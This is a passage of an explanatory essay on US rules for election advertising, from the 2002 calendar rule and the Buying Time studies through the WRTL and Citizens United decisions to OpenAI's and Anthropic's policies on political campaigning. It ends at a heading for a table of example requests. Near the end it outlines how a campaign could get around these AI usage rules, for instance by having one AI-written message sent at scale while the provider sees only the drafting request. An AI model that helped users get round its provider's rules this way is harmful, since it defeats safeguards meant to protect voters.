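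The main objection to the calendar rule was that it would also catch ads about legislation, since Congress often votes on important bills in the autumn. In September 1998, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, ran an ad called "Barker" against a trade bill known as Fast Track. It showed a fairground barker running a shell game while a narrator accused Congress of trying to sneak the bill through. The ad named the local representative only at the end, when it asked viewers to call and urge a "no" vote. The House had scheduled that vote for September 25, less than six weeks before the election. David Magleby, an expert witness for the law's defenders, had written that he would presume any ad naming a candidate was electioneering, but he agreed under cross-examination that "Barker" was not.

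The Brennan Center, which had published the count of magic words, tried to measure how common such ads were. Its two *Buying Time* studies, on the elections of 1998 and 2000, used recordings from a commercial tracking firm that monitored the 75 largest media markets, home to more than 80% of American households. For each ad, the firm produced a storyboard with the full script and a still picture from every few seconds. Goldstein's students read the storyboards and answered 26 questions about each one. The studies covered more than 2,100 different ads for 1998 and more than 3,500 for 2000.

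Many of the questions were factual, such as whether the ad named a candidate. The question that mattered most in court called for an opinion on whether the ad was meant to inform viewers about a bill or issue or get them to act on it, or to turn them for or against a particular candidate. Students could also answer that they were unsure. Lawyers on both sides called ads of the first kind "genuine" issue ads and the rest "sham" ones. The researchers were therefore using a functional test applied by undergraduates to count the mistakes of a bright-line rule.

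The researchers gave the students no training for this because they wanted an ordinary viewer's impression and feared that instructions would impose their own. The students did well on one check, judging that 99% of candidates' own ads were meant to help or hurt a candidate. But that check tests only whether they could recognise electioneering, and the dispute was about whether they could tell when an ad was not electioneering.

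James Gibson, a political scientist who testified for the law's opponents, suspected that the students had used a shortcut, marking an ad as electioneering whenever a politician appeared in it. That would make the exercise partly circular, because the calendar rule also depends on whether a politician appears, so the students and the rule would agree even where both were wrong. The students can't have used the shortcut every time, since they judged some ads that named candidates to be genuine issue ads, but they may have relied on it for others. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist whom the Brennan Center asked to review Gibson's criticisms, replied correctly that the survey set out to record viewers' perceptions. But a court can't use those perceptions to determine how many ads the law would catch by mistake unless they are accurate.

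### Two denominators

*Buying Time 1998* reported that the calendar rule would have caught 7% of genuine issue ads. The calculation Gibson wanted gives 14.7%. The figures differ almost entirely because of their denominators. Both can use the same numerator, the 713 broadcasts that named a candidate, ran in the 60 days before the election and counted as genuine in the final data.

The Brennan Center divided by all broadcasts of genuine issue ads in 1998, so its figure is a false positive rate. That total was roughly 10,000 if 713 broadcasts were 7% of it. Gibson divided by the 4,847 issue-ad broadcasts, genuine or sham, that named a candidate in the 60-day window. The 713 broadcasts are 14.7% of that total, so his figure is a false discovery rate.

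A group planning a year of advertising about health policy would want to know the false positive rate, which indicates how much of that advertising the law would touch. A judge who wants to know whether most of the ads the law covers are ones it was meant to cover would look at the false discovery rate. Lupia (2002), in *Rebuttal Report of Dr. Arthur Lupia*, considered both questions reasonable and objected only to Gibson's claim that the Brennan Center's question was "virtually meaningless".

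Each figure can also change for reasons unrelated to how the law treats genuine ads. Twice as many sham ads in the autumn of 1998 would have cut the false discovery rate from 14.7% to about 8%. The false positive rate depends on how much of the calendar the researchers include. Gibson asked why they had started counting on January 1. Jonathan Krasno, who co-wrote the 1998 study, answered that they had no data for 1997 and that adding it would have lowered the percentage further. But Gibson also argued that an ad in March is no substitute for one in October, when more people are paying attention, and counting more months doesn't address that objection.

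People on both sides of the dispute confused the two measures. In March 2002, Senator Olympia Snowe told the Senate that the rule would have caught just 1% of the genuine issue ads that named candidates in 2000. She then said that, "in other words", 99% of the ads naming candidates in the last 60 days were electioneering. That is a different claim, though confusing the two did little harm for 2000, when both error rates happened to be low. Roll Call's *Issue-Ad Report at Heart of Reform Debate*, a newspaper account of the court case, gave the sham share of ads in the 1998 window as 93%, apparently by subtracting 7% from 100%. The share was about 85% in the final data.

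Internal Brennan Center messages that came out in the lawsuit showed one author putting the correct figure at 11.38% instead of 7%, and another at 13.8%, according to Roll Call, but the centre did not publish a correction. The 13.8% is a false discovery rate, close to the 14.7% that the law's own experts later calculated. The basis of the 11.38% is unclear. For a time in 2001, the centre thought the 7% was a share of distinct ads rather than of broadcasts, but it later returned to its original explanation.

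### Which ads counted as genuine

The choice of denominator could double the 1998 figure. Changing the classification of a few ads could quadruple it.

For 1998, Gibson found eight ads that he believed students had first marked as genuine and Goldstein had then changed to electioneering. These ads ran 2,405 times in the window. Adding those broadcasts to the 713 gives 3,118 of 4,847, or 64%, the highest estimate anyone offered. Gibson lowered his range to between 50.5% and 60.1% after seeing more of the data.

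Krasno (2002) defended the changes in *Response to Professor Gibson's November 5th Supplemental Rebuttal* by describing the ads. Two AFL-CIO spots tied candidates to Newt Gingrich, the unpopular Republican Speaker, over a plan for Social Security money. Three spots from a term-limits group attacked candidates who had refused to sign its pledge, and two of these showed spaghetti going limp in boiling water to suggest that politicians lose their backbone in Washington. The term-limits ads ran in the last weeks of three very close races, months after the refusals. One target, Representative Merrill Cook, said the group had threatened him with a campaign costing more than $100,000 if he didn't sign. The coding sheets were also inconsistent. Students who marked an ad as genuine should have skipped the next 12 questions, but somebody had answered them for these five ads.

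This account of those five ads is convincing, and it makes 64% very hard to believe. It is less convincing as a defence of the method, because the researchers had left the students untrained to get an ordinary viewer's impression, and an expert then replaced that impression when it looked wrong. Leon noticed this too, but still accepted the studies as reliable.

The changes for 2000 were rushed. In March 2001, with a Senate debate approaching, the Brennan Center phoned Goldstein at an airport baggage carousel in Florida and read him the scripts of several ads. He overruled many of his students' judgments without seeing the storyboards. This left only three ads in the window that counted as genuine. Together they were broadcast 331 times, or 0.6% of the total, and Holman and McLoughlin (2002) told general readers in *Buying Time* that the figure was under 1%. Restoring three ads that Goldstein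 had changed raises it to 2.3%. During the lawsuit, Goldstein learned of six more that students had originally called genuine, and including them raises the figure to 17%.

The table applies both denominators to each classification. The entries marked "about" are calculations from the figures in Leon's opinion.

| Election and classification | Genuine broadcasts caught | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
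|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, final data | 713 | about 7% | 14.7% |
| 1998, with Gibson's eight ads restored | 3,118 | about 25% | 64% |
| 2000, as published | 331 | under 1% | 0.6% |
| 2000, with three ads restored | about 1,400 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 2000, with six more restored | about 10,300 | about 19% | 17% |

In 2000, the two denominators give similar answers under either classification, so almost the whole range from 0.6% to 17% comes from how nine ads are classified. The 1998 figure is just as sensitive to classification, because 455 of the 713 broadcasts classified as genuine were of a single ad, "HMO said No". If that ad was electioneering, the false discovery rate falls from 14.7% to 5.3%.

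The six ads behind the 17% were versions of one commercial by Citizens for Better Medicare, the drug manufacturers' group. Its former executive director, Timothy Ryan, testified that much of its advertising strategy before the 2000 election was aimed at supporting candidates the AFL-CIO had attacked. Students who read only a storyboard could not have known that, and some may reasonably have concluded that the ad was about prescription drugs. But Ryan's testimony is better evidence of the ads' purpose than the storyboard is, and 17% is too high if the ads are judged by their purpose.

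Some of Goldstein's reclassifications hurt the case for the law. In later academic work, he reconsidered 30 ads from 2000 and moved 26 from electioneering to genuine. Haste and an understandable tendency to double-check unwelcome answers probably explain the low published figure better than a plan to mislead does.

### The tax on red cars

Lupia made a more basic criticism of both sides. The Brennan Center and Gibson had counted ads from before the law and assumed that sponsors would keep making the same ads at the same times. This is like estimating the burden of a tax on red cars by counting the red cars on the road. The estimate will be too high, because some drivers will buy blue ones.

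A group whose ad fell under the rule could run it anyway and accept the restrictions on funding and disclosure, remove the candidate and run it on the same dates, or keep the candidate and move the ad outside the window. Lupia argued that the more groups removed the candidate or moved the ad, the less the law would restrict them and the less the high estimates would mean.

For some genuine ads, the change would have been trivial. The National Rifle Association had broadcast a half-hour programme about 800 times in California before the 2000 election. According to the association, its only reference to a candidate was a magazine cover showing Al Gore, shown for a few seconds in a segment about joining. Cutting that shot would have taken the programme outside the rule. The association counted the programme as genuine speech that the rule would restrict, and argued that 34% of the affected speech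 in 2000 was genuine when its half-hour programmes were included.

"Barker" would have been harder to adapt. The AFL-CIO could not reschedule it, because the House had fixed the date of the vote. It could have asked viewers to call "your representative", but its witness testified that naming the representative makes viewers more likely to act. A genuine advertiser that successfully adapts its ad can therefore end up with a weaker one, which is another loss the error rates don't count.

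Lupia used the point to defend the law, but it also weakens the law's case, because sponsors of sham ads can adapt too. If they ran their attacks in August or sent them by mail, the share of electioneering that the rule missed would rise above the roughly 20% in the 2000 data. If sham advertisers left the window in greater numbers than genuine ones, the false discovery rate would also rise.

How much each group would adapt depends on what it has to give up. Someone attacking a candidate needs the candidate's name and benefits most from the last few weeks before the election, while someone arguing about a bill can often omit the name but may not be able to choose the date. That favours the calendar rule over the magic words, at least for television. The case is weaker for print and direct mail, where an advertiser can keep both the name and the date. Lupia was writing in October 2002, before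 the law had governed an election, and did not predict how many groups would take each route.

Some groups had reason to want the rule to cover their ads. In March 2002, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a radio ad near Chicago urging Speaker Dennis Hastert, whose primary was days away, to allow a vote on a bill against workplace discrimination. According to an internal email, the organisation wanted grounds to challenge the law and doubted that its ads from the 2000 campaign would qualify. The ad showed that the rule could cover a message about legislation. It also suggests that the ACLU's ordinary advertising had seldom come close to being covered.

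### What three judges did with the numbers

The three judges who heard the challenge considered the same studies and reached three different conclusions. Judge Karen Henderson gave the studies no significant weight and wrote that their authors had "sacrificed scientific objectivity". In her view, the Constitution required something like the magic words in any case, so she would have struck down both the calendar rule and the fallback. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly accepted the studies' general findings about political advertising, but the changes to the students' answers troubled her, and she gave up trying to calculate the percentage of genuine ads. She would still have upheld the calendar rule because she thought it caught too few genuine ads to justify striking it down.

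Leon, who had the deciding vote, used the percentages. To decide whether a speech law is too broad, a court compares the protected speech the law restricts with the speech it may properly restrict. That comparison requires a false discovery rate, so Leon chose Gibson's denominator. He held that 14.7% for 1998 and 17% for 2000 were each a "substantial amount" of protected speech, and joined Henderson in striking down the calendar rule.

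His choice of denominator fits the legal test, but his use of the results is open to criticism. He described the law as "restricting 14.7 percent of genuine issue advocacy in 1998", but that wording describes the false positive rate, which was about 7%. His 17% figure for 2000 also depended on treating the Citizens for Better Medicare ads as genuine, although his own findings of fact cited "substantial evidence" that the group's advertising before the 2000 election was "candidate-centered". Without those ads, the 2000 figure would have been at most 2.3%, and he would have had to decide whether the 1998 figure was enough by itself.

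Leon then joined Kollar-Kotelly in keeping the fallback definition, but he removed the clause requiring that an ad have "no plausible meaning" except as an appeal to vote, because he thought no speaker could tell in advance whether an ad met that test. The remaining definition covered any corporate or union broadcast that promoted, supported, attacked or opposed a federal candidate, at any time of year. He considered this clear enough for a person of ordinary intelligence, who only had to ask whether the ad was neutral.

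The law's own supporters had already shown how hard it could be to classify an ad. Senator John McCain, who co-wrote the law, called one ad a sham, while Craig Holman, who co-wrote *Buying Time 2000*, thought it was genuine. Two other sponsors, Senator Russ Feingold and Representative Marty Meehan, disagreed about whether another ad supported a candidate or attacked him. Under Leon's version, the disagreement between Feingold and Meehan would not have mattered, because the rule covered both kinds of ad, but the one between McCain and Holman would have decided whether a union could pay for the ad. Leon's definition would not have covered "Barker", but it would have covered an attack ad in June. The Supreme Court reinstated the calendar rule in December 2003, before a general election had tested Leon's alternative.

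## The functional-equivalent test and how it has worked

The phrase "functional equivalent of express advocacy" came from a defence of the calendar rule. Opponents of the 2002 law argued that the Constitution protects every ad without explicit words of advocacy, so Congress could not restrict an ad because it named a candidate in October. In *McConnell*, the U.S. Supreme Court answered that it had adopted the magic words in 1976 to save a vague statute and had never made them a constitutional boundary. The Court found the new law clear enough without them and considered them "functionally meaningless" anyway.

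One of the Court's examples was an ad that a group called Citizens for Reform ran in Montana in 1996 about Bill Yellowtail, a candidate for Congress. The narrator accused Yellowtail of hitting his wife, called him a convicted felon, and said he had failed to pay child support and then voted against enforcing it. The ad ended: "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values." The Court didn't believe the ad was designed purely to discuss family values.

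The justices did not resolve the lower court's disagreement over percentages, but they found that the "vast majority" of the ads had an electioneering purpose. They held that the reasons for regulating express advocacy applied equally to its functional equivalent. They said a corporation with a genuine issue ad could leave out the candidate's name or pay for the ad from its separate political fund.

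The Court did not explain how to recognise a functional equivalent, though it came closest when it wrote that the justification for regulation holds if ads "are intended to influence the voters' decisions and have that effect". It also assumed in a footnote that the government might have no good reason to regulate genuine issue ads, which made it likely that someone with such an ad would eventually ask for an exemption.

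### The "Wedding" advertisement

Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion non-profit, asked for one the following summer. On July 26, 2004, it began running a radio ad, "Wedding", about the filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority of senators hold up a vote. In the ad, a pastor asks who is giving the bride away, and her father replies with tips on installing drywall. A narrator then says that it is sometimes unfair to delay an important decision and complains that "a group of Senators" is blocking votes on judicial nominees. The narrator tells listeners to "contact Senators Feingold and Kohl and tell them to oppose the filibuster", and the ad includes a website address.

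Russ Feingold was up for re-election, with a primary on September 14, so from August 15 the group could not use its treasury funds to pay for the ad. It sued, failed to get a court order in time, and did not run its ads during the restricted period.

The Supreme Court decided *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* almost three years later, in 2007. The group conceded that its ads met every element of the calendar rule, which left only the constitutional question. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an ad is the functional equivalent of express advocacy only if it is "susceptible of no reasonable interpretation" except as an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate. He then looked for four features typical of a genuine issue ad and two typical of express advocacy. The table shows the results for "Wedding". The last column applies the same list to the Yellowtail ad, though Roberts did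 not.

| Feature | "Wedding" | The Yellowtail ad |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on a legislative issue | Yes, the filibuster | Barely, one vote on child support |
| Position on the issue | Yes, against delay | Implied |
| Appeal to the public to adopt the position | Yes | Weak |
| Request to contact an official or candidate | Yes | Yes |
| Mention of an election, candidacy, party or challenger | No | No |
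| Position on a candidate's character, qualifications or fitness | No | Yes, on character |

"Wedding" passed easily. Roberts also pointed out that a listener couldn't tell from the ad whether Feingold supported filibusters. He used this to distinguish it from the "Jane Doe" ad in *McConnell*, which condemned the candidate's record.

The Yellowtail ad is harder. Justice Scalia thought the new test "at least arguably" protected it, presumably because of the request for a phone call. The attack on Yellowtail's character weighs against protection, and I think Roberts would have let the government restrict the ad. But he did not say how much weight each feature carries, so a lawyer advising the sponsor could not have been sure.

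### Why Roberts refused to look at intent or effect

The evidence from outside the ad was much worse for Wisconsin Right to Life. Its political action committee had announced "Send Feingold Packing!" as one of its top election priorities. The website named in the ad accused both senators of voting to filibuster "16 out of 16 times". The group started running the ads four days after the Senate left for its summer recess and did not resume them after the election, although the filibuster dispute continued into 2005. Corporations had earmarked more than $50,000 for the ads.

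Roberts set most of this aside because it concerned the group's intent. He argued that under an intent test, the government could demand a trial over any ad the calendar rule covered, even one plainly about a pending bill, and the sponsor's only defence to a criminal charge would be that its motives were pure. Such a test could also make the same ad, broadcast on the same day, legal for one group and illegal for another.

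Investigating a speaker's intent would itself be a punishment. The lower court had assumed that intent might matter, so the law's defenders questioned five people under oath, including the group's executive director and one of its fundraisers, and obtained documents about its plans and finances. Earlier in the case, the FEC itself had told the Supreme Court that a test of the speaker's sincerity would probably be unworkable.

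A test based on an ad's effect had the problem the Court had identified in 1976, that speakers can't know how listeners will understand them. Lawyers would also need experts to estimate whether an ad had affected any votes, and the experts might not reach an answer. Roberts attributed *McConnell*'s words about intent and effect to the *Buying Time* studies and denied that the Court had meant to turn the researchers' question about purpose into a legal test.

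The FEC also argued that the ads were especially effective electioneering because they were subtle, which followed naturally from the finding in *McConnell* that the best campaign ads avoid the magic words. Roberts called this a "heads I win, tails you lose" approach. He was right to reject it, because no issue ad can pass if both an explicit appeal and the lack of one count as proof of electioneering.

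This left courts with the text of the ad and a little basic background, such as whether the legislature was considering the issue. Justice Souter, dissenting, could not see why a reasonable listener might consider what Congress was doing "but not the calendar on the wall". He read *McConnell* as referring to a purpose evident from the ad and its public setting, so courts would not need testimony about motives. The dates of the broadcasts and the contents of the website were public.

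Souter's approach would have avoided the depositions but not the problem of identical ads, because "Wedding" might have been lawful if a group with no record of opposing Feingold had broadcast it. People do interpret a message in light of who sent it, but that makes for an awkward criminal law. Roberts's test has a different drawback. Although its name refers to an ad's function, it depends much more on what the ad's words could mean than on how the ad functioned in Wisconsin in August 2004.

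### Scalia's objection that the test is too vague

Later courts treated the test as controlling, but only two of the nine justices had supported it, because only Justice Alito joined the part of the opinion that set it out. Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas agreed that the group should win but wanted to strike down the calendar rule for corporations and unions altogether, and the other four dissented.

Scalia objected to every test that depends on how the public or a court perceives an ad. The lower court had used five factors, including whether the ad "promotes, attacks, supports, or opposes" the candidate. Scalia asked, "Does attacking the king's position attack the king?" He admitted that Roberts's wording seemed tighter, but said it still depended on what a judge or jury would consider reasonable, perhaps in light of circumstances the speaker knew nothing about, and a speaker who guessed wrong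 could face a felony prosecution.

Scalia also argued from history. In 1976, the Court could have put "susceptible of no reasonable interpretation other than" in front of its definition of advocacy. It had good reason to, since the narrow reading it chose helped lead it to strike down the spending limit. He inferred that the justices must have found the wider wording too vague. Roberts replied that the 1976 Court had been interpreting a particular statute and had not tried to set the constitutional standard for clarity.

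Wisconsin Right to Life had proposed a more mechanical test, with questions such as whether the ad mentioned an election and whether it urged the public to contact a legislator about a current issue. Scalia thought children could answer these consistently. But he argued that any rule clear enough to protect genuine issue ads would also exempt a great many of the ads Congress had meant to restrict, so the calendar rule could not be kept alongside it. He accepted that corporations could evade the magic-words test, but he still preferred it if there had to be a restriction.

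Roberts mainly replied that "the tie goes to the speaker, not the censor". He also noted that courts would apply his test only to ads that already fell under the calendar rule. That limit is an improvement on *Furgatch*, where the court had only its reading of the ad to go on. After 2007, a group that kept candidates out of its ads, or ran the ads in June, did not have to worry about how a judge would read them under this law.

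The rule about ties is less help to a speaker near the boundary, who needs to know in advance which cases a judge will regard as ties. Alito was willing to wait and see whether the test discouraged protected speech, and to reconsider the calendar rule if it did. Scalia answered that nobody could count the ads that groups had decided not to make. This is a fair criticism of Alito's plan, but it also means Scalia could not show how much speech would be lost.

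### Escaping by adding a second meaning

Souter thought the test was far too easy to pass. In his view, *McConnell* had left room to exempt ads purely about issues, while Roberts exempted any ad that could reasonably be read as about an issue, even if it was also an appeal to vote.

| How a reasonable person could read the ad | Under Roberts's test | On Souter's reading of *McConnell* |
|---|---|---|
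| Only as an appeal to vote | Restricted | Restricted |
| As an appeal to vote or as lobbying on an issue | Free | Restricted |
| Only as a message about an issue | Free | Free |

They disagreed only about the middle row, but many issue ads of the late 1990s belonged there. The two positions also give advertisers different incentives. On Souter's view, adding a paragraph about a bill doesn't help, because the appeal to vote is still there. Under Roberts's test, an advertiser avoids the restriction if the ad has one other reasonable reading. The sponsor can keep the candidate's name, the October date and the criticism of the candidate's record, as long as the ad also works as a request to lobby the candidate.

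Souter concluded that the "Jane Doe" ad, which *McConnell* had used as an example of what Congress could restrict, would now be unrestricted. He doubted that Roberts would ever restrict an ad without words of express advocacy, and thought that even some ads with magic words might escape restriction. He also noted that Roberts had more or less reproduced the fallback definition in the 2002 law. So the outcome was much the same as if the Court had overruled its 2003 decision on this point and let the fallback take effect. Scalia counted seven justices who believed the Court had effectively overruled that decision.

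The two justices also disagreed about whether the group needed to name Feingold. Souter said that if the group really cared about the filibuster, it would have lost nothing by telling listeners to "contact your Senators" instead. Scalia replied that the group wanted to put pressure on Feingold personally, and that an ad naming him did this even if nobody called his office. The AFL-CIO had made a similar point about its trade ad, "Barker". Both justices may have been right, because naming a politician can make an ad more effective as both lobbying and electioneering.

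Advertisers did have to give up more to evade the 2007 test than to evade the magic words. Citizens for Reform would probably have had to cut the assault and the felony from its ad, surely the parts most likely to hurt Yellowtail, and build the rest around the child-support vote. An advertiser whose best material was a candidate's voting record would have had to give up much less.

### Eleven factors and a feature film

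The FEC then had to turn Roberts's sentence into a rule advertisers could use. In late 2007 it adopted 11 CFR 114.15, which created a safe harbour for any ad that did not mention an election, a party, an opponent or voting, took no position on a candidate's character or fitness for office, and either urged action on a public issue or proposed a sale, for example of a book. For any other ad, the agency would weigh the signs of express advocacy against the content that supported a different reading, and resolve doubts in the speaker's favour.

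Three years after setting the test, the Supreme Court objected to this way of applying it. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the majority called the rule a "two-part, 11-factor balancing test" and complained that such complex regulations would in practice force a cautious speaker to ask the agency for permission before speaking. Justice Kennedy, who had joined Scalia's objection in 2007, wrote the opinion.

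The criticism seems a little unfair to the FEC, which took most of its factors from Roberts's discussion of "Wedding". Roberts insisted that the test avoid an "open-ended rough-and-tumble of factors", but he needed half a dozen of them to decide an easy case. An agency that wants to treat like cases alike will tend to write such factors down, much as Coenen found that lower courts want subsidiary rules for applying a standard.

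*Citizens United v. FEC* concerned *Hillary: The Movie*, a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, wanted to offer it through video-on-demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. The group argued that the film was a documentary about historical events. The Court called it "a feature-length negative advertisement" and held that it could reasonably be interpreted only as an appeal to vote against Clinton.

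So Souter had been wrong to suspect that only express words would meet the test. The film was an easy case, though, because it argued at length that Clinton was unfit to be president and was not built around a request to lobby her. The test did not help the film's makers, but the Court then struck down the ban on corporate and union spending for everyone. After January 2010, a corporation could pay for such a film from its treasury however a judge interpreted it. The test had governed the ban for only two and a half years, including one general election, which is too little experience to show how often advertisers escaped the ban by giving their ads a second meaning.

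The Court reached a different result on disclosure. Eight justices rejected Citizens United's argument that sponsors should have to identify themselves only when an ad was the functional equivalent of express advocacy. Under the 2002 law, anyone who spends more than $10,000 in a year on electioneering communications must file a report within 24 hours and, in many cases, name donors of $1,000 or more. These duties apply to every ad that meets the calendar rule, including one that is plainly about a bill.

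The justices gave two main reasons. Disclosure does not stop anyone from speaking or limit what they spend, so the government needs a weaker justification for it than for a ban. Voters also have an interest in knowing who is talking about a candidate just before an election, even when the speaker isn't asking for a vote. On this view, requiring a report about a genuine issue ad is not really a mistake, because the report still gives voters useful information.

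That makes the functional test unnecessary for disclosure under the calendar rule. The Court had needed the test to stop a broad rule from banning protected speech. When the rule required only a report, the Court accepted criteria based on whether the ad named a candidate, when it ran, the medium and the size of the audience. Reports can still expose donors to threats, and in *McConnell* the justices had let groups seek an exemption if they could show a reasonable probability of this.

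### The test since 2010

The idea of a functional equivalent survives in federal law mainly through part (b) of 11 CFR 100.22, the FEC's 1995 definition of express advocacy. The definition helps determine which spending a group must report as an independent expenditure, and it can affect whether the group must register as a political committee. Part (b) applies year-round and is not limited to broadcasting, so it can cover an independent group's leaflet, online ad or June television spot that contains no magic words and falls outside the 2002 rule.

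The main challenge to part (b) after *Citizens United* came from The Real Truth About Obama, a group later renamed The Real Truth About Abortion. In 2008, it planned two radio ads about Barack Obama's position on abortion. In "Change", an actor imitating Obama listed the ways he would change America, and a woman then asked, "Is this the change you can believe in?" In "Survivor", a narrator accused Obama of lying about his votes and of "a lack of character and compassion". Neither script included a request for listeners to contact anyone. The group said it had held the ads back because it could not tell whether the FEC would treat them as express advocacy.

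In *The Real Truth About Abortion, Inc. v. Federal Election Commission*, Judge Niemeyer (2012) upheld part (b) for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The same court had ruled part (b) unconstitutional in 2001 because it relied on "the unpredictability of audience interpretation". Niemeyer held that this conclusion could not stand after the Supreme Court accepted a functional-equivalent test in 2003 and 2007. Part (b) also faced an easier standard than the old spending ban, because it led only to disclosure and organisational requirements.

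Part (b) resembles Roberts's test but is not identical to it. It requires that a reasonable person could interpret the ad only as "containing advocacy" of a candidate's election or defeat, and that the ad's "electoral portion" be unmistakable. An ad can contain advocacy and other things, so a sponsor seems less able to escape part (b) by adding material about a bill. However, part (b) keeps the *Furgatch* requirement that the ad clearly seek a vote and not "some other kind of action", so a sponsor might still escape by asking for a phone call. Part (b) also lets the FEC consider how close the election is, a factor Roberts gave little weight.

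Some states have adopted similar language. Florida's election code defines an electioneering communication in state races in almost exactly Roberts's words, and covers newspapers, direct mail and telephone calls as well as broadcasts. But the definition applies only within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of another election, so a sponsor can avoid it either by changing the date or by giving the message another reasonable reading. In 2023, Minnesota extended its definition of express advocacy to include messages, sent at any time of year, that a reasonable person could interpret only as electoral advocacy.

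The FEC might not enforce part (b) even if a court upholds it. Some commissioners have rejected the rule and held to a narrower view of express advocacy. The commission has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party. It needs four votes to pursue a violation, so three commissioners who reject part (b) can block every case that depends on it.

For most of the 2026 midterm campaign, the commission couldn't pursue any violation. It had only two members left. CBS News (2026), in *Weeks before Election Day...*, called the election cycle potentially the most expensive on record. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on December 7 that the agency had been without a quorum for 19 months and had more than 300 enforcement matters waiting. About a third of them were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

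Staff continued to publish the reports that groups sent in. Whether a group reported an ad under part (b) therefore depended largely on how the group itself read the ad, and it faced little immediate risk if it read the ad in its own favor. The Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7 on two Republican nominees, who would join the two remaining Democrats and restore the quorum. All four commissioners would then have to agree before the agency could act on a case.

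## What AI companies' policies on political campaigning prohibit

US election law governs who may pay for a political message and what they must disclose. AI companies can act earlier by refusing to help write the message. Because they are private businesses, the First Amendment arguments behind the magic words do not apply to them, and the harshest penalty they can usually impose on a user is closing an account. Their policies can therefore use terms that a court would reject as too vague in a criminal law.

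OpenAI and Anthropic have used this freedom differently. OpenAI prohibits campaign messages produced in bulk, even if they are true. Anthropic used to prohibit all campaign content, but it now allows honest campaign messages and focuses on prohibiting deceptive ones.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's early policies banned all types of campaign and lobbying content. The company explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it had thought this appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown. A ban on a whole subject is hard to evade by rewording, because an appeal for a candidate is still about the candidate however it is phrased. But it can also block other work on the subject, and users complained that Anthropic's ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

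From September 15, 2025, Anthropic instead prohibited deceptive and disruptive political uses, along with "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The targeting clause applied even to honest messages. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* had already listed voter profiling and targeting among the abuses the company tested for.

The clause lasted 14 months. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new policies and found that it was missing from the version that took effect on November 12, 2026. That was nine days after the midterm elections, so the clause still applied on Election Day. The same revision removed automatically generated content for publication from Anthropic's list of high-risk uses. Under the old list, someone publishing AI-written political articles automatically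 had to have a person review them and had to disclose the use of AI.

The new version covers deception in more detail. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across several sections, so it combined them into one that covers both commercial and political deception.

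Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bars fake personas that mislead people about who is speaking or how widely a view is held. It also bars hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion. A separate section on elections prohibits false or misleading information about candidates and mass automated messages to voters that "conceal their artificial origin".

The privacy section still limits what a campaign can do with personal data. One clause restricts building profiles of people from several sources to sell or disclose without their consent, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Since the policy no longer prohibits targeted campaigning as such, the clause no longer seems to cover a firm that sells voter profiles for honest, targeted messages.

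### What OpenAI means by campaigning

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "political campaigning", which sounds like Anthropic's old ban, but OpenAI's guidance narrows the term considerably. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines it as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It adds that "Advocacy may be direct or implied", so users can't avoid the restriction just by leaving out "vote for".

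OpenAI's restrictions apply to everyone, not only official campaigns. Users may not produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls or posts at scale, choose which voter should get which message, or run a campaign chatbot for the public. Individualised messages are prohibited even if a person reviews them before sending. Campaigns may use OpenAI's products to summarise polls, plan events, analyse data and draft speeches.

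OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". In an October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its ban on scaled messaging includes images and video. It also refuses to run political ads on its platform.

The Supreme Court might well have found "implied" too vague in 1976, when it worried that speakers would hedge and trim what they said to avoid prison. A ChatGPT user who misjudges what the word covers may lose an account, but can still write the message by hand. The word also matters only if a message counts as "scaled", much as Roberts's 2007 test applied only to ads the calendar rule already covered. But Congress put numbers in the calendar rule, such as 60 days and 50,000 people, while OpenAI gives no number for "scaled".

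Google is harder to compare because its elections page covers the whole company. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* set that page, which mentions generative AI several times, beside the OpenAI and Anthropic election statements. The December 2024 version of Google's general policy for generative AI barred misleading claims about democratic processes made to deceive. It had no separate rule on campaigning, so it was closer to Anthropic's approach than to OpenAI's.

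### What triggers the rules

| Trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic since November 12, 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Advocacy about a candidate, party or ballot measure | Not enough by itself | A name is a surface feature, but advocacy is a matter of function |
| Wording | No particular words needed | No particular words needed | Surface feature |
| Deception | Prohibited | Prohibited, and the main trigger | Function |
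| Scale | Central, but with no number | Matters for automated messages that conceal their origin | Surface feature |
| Automation | Automated outreach and public campaign chatbots prohibited | Allowed, but public chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Surface feature |
| Targeting | Prohibited | No longer prohibited as such | Surface feature |
| Distribution | Connecting messages to outside sending tools prohibited | Networks that hide a common source prohibited | Surface feature for OpenAI, function for Anthropic |

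Scale, automation and targeting are surface features, like the medium and audience in the calendar rule, though a reviewer may need to see more than one message to detect them.

To get around OpenAI's rule, a campaign has to give up volume, which is probably much of why it wanted the AI. That is a bigger sacrifice than deleting "vote for" from an ad. But OpenAI may not be able to tell the volume, because a campaign can send one email to a million people and OpenAI may see only the request to write it.

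A campaign can avoid Anthropic's rule on automated messages more easily, by disclosing that a machine wrote them. Issue advertisers in the 1990s also avoided regulation by adding something to their ads, usually a request for a phone call. That addition didn't help voters find out who was trying to influence them, whereas a campaign that discloses its use of AI tells voters what Anthropic wanted them to know.

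### Four requests

The table applies both companies' current rules to four invented requests.

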